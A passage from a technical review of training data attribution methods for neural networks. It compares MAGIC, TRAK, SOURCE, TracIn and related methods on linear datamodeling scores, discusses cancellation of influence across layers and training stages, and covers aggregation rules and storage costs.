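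MAGIC computes the exact response to a small change in each example's weight, and its LDS is far higher than that of existing methods. With a random 1% of CIFAR-10 removed, Ilyas and Engstrom report 0.96 for MAGIC and about 0.25 for the existing methods they tested, TRAK and EK-FAC. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of each change. TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions had the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom rescaled them before plotting.

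In the fixed-seed tests that Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, exact influence had an LDS of 0.909 with 1% of CIFAR-10 removed and 0.778 with 5% removed. For a fine-tuned language model, the LDS was above 0.995. That model had 92 million parameters and was already pretrained. The experiment attributed only a fine-tuning stage of 256 steps, with a peak learning rate 120 times lower than in pretraining. Because this fine-tuning changes the model so little, the model should respond almost linearly to changes in its data. Exact influence may not predict as well for pretraining.

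It is tempting to set 0.909 beside TRAK's 0.271, but the two figures come from different tests.

| | Park and colleagues | Ilyas and Engstrom | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data removed | 50% | 1% to 20% | 1% and 5% |
| Seeds in retraining | Average over five | Same seed as the original model | Same seed as the original model |
| Output | Margin | Loss | Loss |
| What the scores must predict | The average behaviour of new models | The behaviour of one particular model | The behaviour of one particular model |
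| CIFAR-10 LDS | TRAK: 0.271 | MAGIC: 0.96 at 1% | MAGIC: 0.909 at 1%, 0.778 at 5% |

Two of these differences favour exact influence. Retraining noise caps the LDS at about 0.77 in TRAK's test, and a fixed seed removes that noise. Small removals are also easier to predict. Exact influence's score fell by 0.13 when the share of data removed rose from 1% to 5%, and removing half the data is ten times the 5% removal.

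The fixed-seed test also puts TRAK at a disadvantage, because its averaged scores don't describe any one model. TRAK's result of about 0.25 on this test happens to be close to the 0.271 from its own test, but the similarity isn't evidence of whether TRAK is equally accurate on both.

The gap between 0.96 and 0.25 is still real, since all the methods were tested against the same retrained models. But it is a gap in predicting what this model would have done with slightly different data. To compare the methods on the question TRAK addresses, one could compute exact influence for several seeds, average the scores, and test them on half-size training sets with averaged outputs. Ilyas and Engstrom describe this kind of averaging but don't report a test of it.

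The figures for exact influence also vary between papers. Two papers report 0.96 and 0.909 for the same type of network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed. Their training recipes differed (one had 12 epochs and the other 20, for example), and the recipe can affect how smoothly the model responds to changes in its data.

*Bergson* reports a similar comparison that also includes SOURCE. It uses Ilyas and Engstrom's set-up for fine-tuning GPT-2 and tests every method on the same retrained models.

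| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar, an influence-function method with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

MAGIC's near-perfect score shows that the model's response to these removals was almost linear, so the other methods' errors must come from how they estimate that response. Some of SOURCE's error may come from averaging over batch orders, since this test uses a single fixed order.

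### Training the final model further

Many people who want to attribute a model's behaviour have only the final model, for example because they downloaded it. They can't retrain it from scratch, so retraining is an awkward standard for their scores. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose *further training* as the standard instead. It works like this:

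1. Start from the final model and train it for some more steps on all the data.
2. Go back to the final model and train it for the same number of steps without one example.
3. Take the difference in the query's loss between the two results.
4. Repeat with different random orders of the data and average the differences.

The result measures how sensitive the final model is to an example, which can differ from how much the example contributed during training. Later training may have erased the example's early effect, yet the model could still respond strongly to seeing it again.

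Further training connects gradient dot products with influence functions. Suppose the model is at a minimum, and consider one direction in parameter space with curvature $\sigma$. After $K$ further steps at learning rate $\eta$, leaving out an example shifts the parameters along that direction by the example's gradient times

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma)^K}{\sigma}.$$

For a single step, this expression equals $\eta$ regardless of the curvature, so the effect on the query is a gradient dot product. As the number of steps grows, the expression approaches $1/\sigma$, which gives the influence function. SOURCE uses the same expression for a segment of training.

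This example has two directions with curvatures 1 and 0.1, a learning rate of 0.1, and a query with gradient $(1,1)$. Training example A has gradient $(3,0)$ and example B has $(0,1)$. Their dot products with the query's gradient are 3 and 1, which rank A higher, but their influence function scores are 3 and 10, which rank B higher. The last two columns show the cosine similarity between the true effects and each set of scores, which is 1 when they are proportional.

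| Further steps | Effect of leaving out A | Effect of leaving out B | Similarity to dot products | Similarity to influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 6.34 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 10.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Neither set of scores is wrong. They answer the question for different amounts of further training.

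Wei and colleagues ran the experiment on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a text-sentiment task. They left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and averaged over 100 random orders. Consistent with the first half of the pattern, gradient dot products began with some of the highest similarities of any method, but their similarity fell as further training went on.

The second half held only partly. Influence-function methods were steadier, and some improved with more steps, but none reached the peak that the dot products had reached earlier. This may be because the networks needed many more steps or because the approximations of curvature were too crude. Real networks also stop behaving like the simple model above once their parameters have moved far enough. On CIFAR-10 and the sentiment task, all methods agreed much less well with the results of further training. TRAK computed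 from the single final model did poorly, as expected, because it relies so heavily on averaging.

Agreement also rose as Wei and colleagues averaged the further training over more random orders, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20. The attribution scores didn't change, so all of the improvement came from reducing noise in the results they were compared against.

These results help explain TracIn's low LDS. A gradient dot product is often a reasonable estimate of what happens over the next few steps, but the LDS tests predictions about the final model. Further training could also start from an early checkpoint, which would directly test whether TRAK's one-epoch scores are accurate for a one-epoch model.

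### Telling the errors apart

TRAK's LDS with fully trained CIFAR-10 models is 0.308, far below 1, partly because of noise in the retrained models. The noise estimate by Vary and colleagues implies a maximum LDS of 0.77, and dividing by that maximum raises 0.308 to about 0.40. The same correction multiplies every LDS in the epoch-by-epoch test by 1.3, so retraining noise can't explain why gradients from later epochs give a higher LDS.

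The number of retraining subsets matters much less. A Spearman correlation computed from a few subsets is biased toward zero, and Vary and colleagues give a formula for correcting this. By that formula, a true LDS of 0.3 would be underestimated on average by about 0.06 with four subsets and about 0.003 with 100.

Changing the size of the attribution ensemble isolates the noise in the scores themselves. Vary and colleagues forecast the LDS of larger ensembles from only two members (five for TRAK on CIFAR-10), and their forecasts came within 0.008 of the measured values on CIFAR-10 and QNLI. If TRAK's scores are as noisy on CIFAR-10 as they appeared to be on CIFAR-2, averaging 100 models still leaves enough noise to lower the LDS by about 15%. Correcting for that too would raise the LDS from 0.40 to roughly 0.47.

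Running the one-epoch test with 10 models as well as 100 would show whether the errors in early scores are mostly random or mostly systematic. If they are mostly random, the LDS should roughly triple from 10 models to 100, as TRAK's did on FashionMNIST. If the early scores are systematically wrong about the final model, the LDS should barely change.

The gap between about 0.47 and 1 comes from approximation, the way TRAK combines its models, and interactions between examples. Exact influence with a fixed seed isolates the shortfall caused by assuming a linear response, which on CIFAR-10 was 0.09 at 1% and 0.22 at 5%. At 50%, a linear datamodel fitted to enough retrained models would show the best any additive score could do. If that limit were well above 0.47, most of TRAK's remaining error would come from its own approximations, including its linearised network and random projection.

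To isolate the errors that aggregation causes, one has to keep the models and gradients fixed and change only the rule that combines them. Park and colleagues did this on CIFAR-2, and the worst rule's LDS was about three quarters lower than TRAK's. For SOURCE, averaging the parameters within each segment, instead of the gradients and curvature, lowered the LDS on FashionMNIST from 0.46 to 0.42. So the combination rule can matter as much as any other part of the method.

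All these experiments test predictions about the final model, so a method doesn't score worse for hiding an early contribution that a later one offset. Detecting that error would require the retrained models' outputs from several epochs and separate scores for each checkpoint.

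## Ways to aggregate scores that keep disagreement visible

Researchers have measured cancellation more thoroughly across parameters than over training time. A gradient dot product has one term for every parameter, so they can compare scores with and without particular layers.

### Cancellation across parameters

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that some parameters contribute mostly clutter to an attribution score. For a group of parameters $W$ they define the ratio

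$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_c \eta_c\sum_i\lVert\nabla_W L(z_i;\theta_c)\rVert}{\sum_c\lVert W_{c+1}-W_c\rVert}.$$

The numerator adds up the sizes of all the training examples' gradients at each checkpoint $c$, multiplied by the learning rate $\eta_c$. The denominator adds up how far the parameters moved from each checkpoint to the next. The ratio is high when the examples' gradients are large but point in opposing directions, so the parameters barely move.

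Biases are the clearest case. A bias is a number that a unit adds to its output whatever the input is, so nearly every example has a gradient for it. In a small network that sorted news articles into four topics, only 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the embedding layer were biases. Their summed gradients were slightly larger than those of all the other weights (627,206 against 559,142), but the biases moved much less during training (0.74 against 4.37). Yeh and colleagues report a $C$ of 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. The printed totals would give ratios about 50 times larger for both groups, which doesn't affect the comparison between them.

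To test the scores, they removed the training examples with the highest TracIn scores for each query, retrained, and measured the change in the model's output for the correct class. They then did the same with the lowest-scoring examples. Leaving the 102 biases out of the score strengthened both effects. The drop in output after removing the highest-scoring examples grew from 0.036 to 0.065, and the rise after removing the lowest-scoring ones grew from 0.011 to 0.046.

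Layers differed too. Good scores give a negative number in the third column below and a positive one in the fourth.

| Layer used for the score | $C$ | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
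| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend the embedding layer, which stores one vector for each word. Two texts' gradients overlap there only in the words they share, including the start and end markers. The gradient of a word's vector also depends on context, because it passes back through every higher layer. For example, the gradients for "not" had a similarity of 0.34 between two sentence pairs that had the same label and used the word to negate something. The similarity was −0.05 when one of the pairs instead contained "not only".

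On a toxic-comment task with BERT, an older language model, removing the examples that embedding scores ranked as most helpful lowered the output for the correct class by 0.100, compared with 0.013 for last-layer TracIn scores. This is a large practical gain but weaker evidence about cancellation, because the BERT tests didn't include the layers in between, and an embedding layer differs from a last layer in many ways besides $C$.

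### Whether cancellation makes scores worse

Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested the idea on newer and larger models in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They took eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and flipped 20% of the training labels. They fine-tuned a model on up to 4,500 of these examples and scored every example at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. They then removed the lowest-scoring 30% and retrained. They repeated each test with ten seeds.

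The embedding layer again had the least cancellation. But across groups of layers in RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, the rank correlation between $C$ and accuracy after filtering was between −0.3 and 0.3. If cancellation made the scores worse, these correlations should have been clearly negative. In the larger models, filtering with scores from early and middle attention layers usually gave the best accuracy.

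This is good evidence that $C$ is a poor guide for choosing layers in this kind of filtering. It tests the earlier recommendation less directly, because Vitel and Chhabra kept the embeddings frozen during fine-tuning, computed $C$ at a single checkpoint, and filtered for a whole validation set, whereas Yeh and colleagues removed examples separately for each query.

Vitel and Chhabra also prove that parameters with high cancellation can improve a score. Suppose a mislabelled example has a gradient of −1 for parameter $\theta$ and −5 for parameter $\omega$, while a clean example has gradients of +2 and +5. The two gradients for $\omega$ cancel completely, so its $C$ is infinite. But $\omega$ separates the two examples better than $\theta$ does, because its gradients have opposite signs and differ by 10, compared with 3 for $\theta$.

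| Query's gradient for $\theta$ and $\omega$ | Scores from $\theta$ alone (mislabelled, clean) | Scores from both (mislabelled, clean) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −1, 2 | −6, 7 |
| 1 and −0.3 | −1, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 and −1 | −1, 2 | 4, −3 |

Adding $\omega$ widens the gap from 3 to 13 for the query in the top row and removes it for the one in the middle row. The theorem only establishes that some query like the top one exists, and Vitel and Chhabra note that the opposite also happens. The theorem also uses the gap's absolute value, so the bottom row would count as an improvement even though the mislabelled example now looks like the helpful one.

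$C$ detects disagreement between examples at about the same time, but a low value doesn't show whether one example's effect later reversed. Suppose training uses one example per step, and two examples each move a parameter up by 1 between the first and second checkpoints, then down by 1 between the second and third. The gradient sizes add up to 4. The parameter moves by 2 in each interval, so the denominator is also 4 and $C$ is 1, which means no cancellation. Yet each example's effects on the parameter add up to zero over the run.

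### Ranks and votes

Vitel and Chhabra also tried replacing the average over layers and validation examples. In a plain average, one very large score can outweigh all the others. Their *Rank* rule orders the training examples from lowest to highest score for each layer and validation example, then adds up each training example's positions. Their *Vote* rule uses only the bottom of each ordering. The lowest-scoring example gets $k$ votes, the next gets $k-1$, and so on down to zero, and the examples with the most votes are removed first.

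Here are five training examples scored by three layers for one validation example. Positions count from 0, and $k=2$.

| Example | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum | Sum of positions | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −3 | +2 | −4 | 4 | **4** |
| B | −2 | −2 | −1 | −5 | **3** | 3 |
| C | +1 | +1 | −12 | **−10** | 6 | 2 |
| D | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 8 | 0 |
| E | 0 | +2 | +1 | +3 | 9 | 0 |

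The three rules each pick a different example as the worst. The sum picks C because of one extreme score. Rank picks B, which is second-lowest in every layer. Vote picks A, which is lowest in two layers, even though A has the highest score in layer 3. Vote therefore limits the effect of extreme scores, but it hides disagreement as the sum does.

On Mistral 7B, the choice of rule mattered a lot. The table gives test accuracy in percent after filtering with scores from all layers. In QNLI the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, in SST-2 to classify sentiment, and in CoLA to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. DataInf is an approximate influence function, and Cosine is the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths.

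| Method | Rule | QNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Mean | 72.1 | 73.9 | 75.5 |
| TracIn | Rank | 79.1 | 83.0 | 75.4 |
| TracIn | Vote | 84.4 | 90.7 | 76.4 |
| DataInf | Mean | 80.2 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| DataInf | Vote | 84.1 | 89.5 | 76.6 |
| Cosine | Mean | 78.3 | 85.9 | 73.4 |
| Cosine | Vote | 79.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Random removal | – | 76.9 | 80.8 | 77.9 |

With a plain mean, TracIn did worse than removing examples at random on all three tasks. Voting made it much better than random on QNLI and SST-2, but lowered accuracy for Cosine on SST-2 by 20 points. On RoBERTa-Large and Llama, both new rules tended to lower accuracy on CoLA and on QQP, a task about duplicate questions.

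The pattern suggests that voting helps mainly by limiting very large gradients. Cosine scores already divide by gradient length, so they have less to gain. But Rank and Vote also skip validation examples that the model gets wrong, while the mean includes them. Those examples tend to have large gradients and could dominate the mean. Averaging over only the correctly predicted validation examples would show how much of the gain comes from voting.

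### Before voting across checkpoints

All these scores came from one checkpoint per run, so nobody has shown that the rules work for combining checkpoints. Three problems could arise.

Ranking the examples at each checkpoint discards the size of their scores. Suppose an example scores +0.4 at an early checkpoint, the highest of any example, and −0.001 at each of two late checkpoints, where the gradients are tiny. Its net score is +0.398, but it ranks last at both late checkpoints and so gets the most votes possible at two checkpoints out of three. Multiplying each checkpoint's scores by its learning rate doesn't change the rankings, so the weights would have to be applied to the votes instead.

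Some checkpoints also add less information than others. Ten saved near the end of training would produce nearly identical votes and together outweigh a single early one. Vote also uses only the lowest scores, so it would flag an example that was harmful at a few checkpoints even if it was very helpful at the rest.

A fair test would compute scores at the same checkpoints, combine them by mean, Rank and Vote, and retrain after each kind of filtering. It should include the best single checkpoint as a baseline, because adding checkpoints may not help. The number of votes, $k$, would also need tuning. On Qwen-2.5 1.5B, TracIn and DataInf worked best at finding flipped labels when $k$ was between 10 and 50, while Cosine did better with larger values.

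### Steps of generation

Some models produce an output in many steps, and a training example's score can change from step to step. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it little by little until an image remains. In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) computed separate TRAK scores for steps of this process, averaging over 100 separately trained models for CIFAR-10. Each score estimates a training example's effect on how well the model could, at that step, remove noise from its current estimate of the finished image.

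For the same generated image, scores about 500 steps apart (out of 1,000) were nearly uncorrelated. In one case, the model generated a red car on a grey background. A training image of a red car on grass had the highest score in the early steps, while the car's shape was forming, and the lowest score later, possibly because of its background.

Such reversals were about as common as they would be with random scores, so a high score at one step makes a low score at a distant step neither more nor less likely. Noise may explain part of the low correlation. Splitting the 100 models into two halves and comparing their scores for the same step would show how high the correlation could have been given the noise.

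Scores may really change between steps because different features of an image are decided at different times. In a generated image of a horse, the horse became recognisable between about steps 650 and 500 (the steps count down to 0). After that, the lowest-scoring training images showed horses too. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that by then the image could no longer become anything else, so training images could influence only undecided features such as colour.

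*Looped transformers* raise a similar issue. They apply the same block of layers several times before producing an output, so the gradient for the block's parameters is a sum with one part per loop. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, use this to split a TracIn score. If $\phi_t$ is the part of the query's gradient from loop $t$, the score for that loop is

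$$I_t(z,q)=\sum_c\eta_c\,\nabla L(z;\theta_c)\cdot\phi_t(q;\theta_c),$$

and the loop scores add up exactly to TracIn for the shared block. Suppose there is one checkpoint with a learning rate of 1, the training example's gradient is $(1,1)$, and the query's gradient has parts $(2,1)$ from the first loop and $(-1,-2)$ from the second. The loop scores are +3 and −3, and the TracIn score is 0. Kaissis and colleagues give the detection of such hidden effects as one use of their method.

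They also add up the absolute loop scores over all training examples, which gives a gross measure for each loop. In later loops, this measure stayed higher for hard Sudoku puzzles than for easy ones. The hard puzzles also gained the most accuracy from extra loops.

It's easy to mistake these results for evidence about training.

| Kind of step | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion step | The partly finished image | The model's parameters |
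| Loop | The network's internal activity | The model's parameters |
| Training step | The model's parameters | The query |

A sign change between diffusion steps or loops shows that an example affects parts of one computation differently, but it doesn't show that the effect changed during training. The loop score still sums over the checkpoints $c$, so early and later contributions to the same loop can cancel.

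### Sums that can be taken apart again

The general remedy is to postpone the sum. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, go furthest in this direction. They divide a model's output into contributions from each training example $i$, training step $s$ and parameter $j$. With signs arranged so that a positive contribution raises the output,

$$f(q;\theta_N)=f(q;\theta_0)+\sum_i\sum_s\sum_j c_{i,s,j}(q)+\text{weight decay}.$$

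The last term is the effect of *weight decay*, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step regardless of the data. Summing the contributions over parameters and steps gives one score per example, as in TracIn. Summing them over examples and the parameters of one layer gives that layer's history during training.

The division is exact in theory, even for AdamW, whereas TracIn gives a first-order estimate. It averages the query's gradient along the straight line between the parameters before and after each step. The sums reproduced every prediction of three small trained models with 100 points on each line, but only 75% of the predictions of a transformer trained on modular addition with 10 points.

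Like TracIn scores, these contributions describe what happened during the run, not what would have happened without an example.

To reveal cancellation over time, one has to take the absolute value at each step or stage before adding. Eichin and colleagues define an "accumulated importance" that takes absolute values only after adding up the selected steps, so an example that contributes +0.7 early and −0.7 late would have an importance of 0 over the whole run.

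### Reading a table of checkpoints

A much smaller table, with one number per example, query, checkpoint and seed, is enough to look for sign changes. Suppose that in runs with four different seeds, two training examples, X and Y, have these step contributions to one query, summed within each of four stages of training.

| Example | Seed | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Net | Gross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
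| X | 1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 1.5 |
| X | 2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.3 |
| X | 3 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| X | 4 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Y | 1 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Y | 2 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 1.5 |
| Y | 3 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.3 |
| Y | 4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.4 | 1.4 |

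Both examples have average net scores near zero and an average gross score of 1.4. Someone with only the first seed would see two examples with large, offsetting contributions.

X and Y differ in how consistent their signs are across runs. X is positive in all four runs at stages 1 and 2 and negative in all four at stages 3 and 4, so its sign change is repeatable. Y is positive in two of the four runs at every stage, so its contributions look like noise. Gross influence reflects this difference if each stage is averaged over the seeds before taking absolute values. X's stage averages are +0.5, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, so its gross influence is still 1.4. Y's averages are +0.05, 0, 0 and 0, so its gross influence falls to 0.05.

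Agreement across four seeds is weaker evidence when there are many examples to search. Suppose that signs are random but stay the same within each half of training, because neighbouring checkpoints give similar scores. The chance that all four runs are positive early and negative late is $(1/2)^8$, or 1 in 256. Among 50,000 irrelevant examples, about 195 would show X's pattern. It's safer to pick candidates with some seeds and check them with different seeds.

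Scores averaged across runs also have to come from the same stage of training. If the model learns a skill at step 1,000 in one run and step 2,000 in another, averaging by step number could cancel a reversal that occurs in both. Aligning the runs by loss, or by accuracy on that skill, reduces this problem.

The same layout works for other quantities. A table of timed removal effects shows which uses of an example mattered to the final model. TRAK scores can also go in the table, but they require more seeds, and the table should list their residual and kernel terms separately.

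### What it costs to keep the detail

ExPLAIND's full table is too large to store for most models. For a model with a million parameters, trained on 50,000 examples for 10,000 steps, the table has 500 trillion entries for a single output on one query, or about two million gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Summing over parameters during the calculation reduces this to 2 gigabytes.

A table of checkpoint scores for 50,000 examples, 1,000 queries, ten checkpoints and five seeds takes 10 gigabytes, compared with 0.2 gigabytes for one combined score per example and query. Those who can't store that much can process one training stage at a time, average its scores over the seeds, and keep running totals of the averages and of their absolute values. The two totals take 0.4 gigabytes and still show whether positive and negative averages cancel across stages, but not at which stages.

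Keeping the projected gradients instead lets people add queries later. At TRAK's 0.8 gigabytes per checkpoint for 50,000 examples, the 50 checkpoints here need about 40 gigabytes. Splitting the gradients by loop multiplies the storage. Kaissis and colleagues compress each loop's gradient in a 135-million-parameter model to about 98,000 numbers. With 32 loops, each example still needs about 13 megabytes per checkpoint.

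If a very large dataset calls for a shortlist, keeping only the highest and lowest combined scores would discard X, whose combined score is near zero. A shortlist for finding sign changes should instead come from gross scores or from the top of each stage's ranking.

### Matching the aggregate to the question

A prediction of how leaving an example out would change the next training run should let opposite contributions cancel, as long as each is measured by its effect on the final model. Exact influence or SOURCE fits this purpose, averaged over seeds if the prediction is about new models in general. Gross influence would overstate the effect of removal, and votes don't estimate the size of that effect.

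Finding out when a model learned a behaviour requires scores from several seeds, kept separate by stage rather than summed. The table can only suggest a time window, which removing or reweighting the data during that window, as Lee and colleagues did, can confirm.

Filtering bad data needs only a reliable ordering at the bottom of the list, so the best rule is whichever gives the most accurate model after retraining. For raw gradient dot products, Vote is worth trying first, with random removal as a baseline because of the results on CoLA. Flipped labels are easy to detect, however, because they are wrong throughout training. An example that is harmful early in training but helpful later may be worth moving to a later point in the run, and retraining once with the new order would be a first check.
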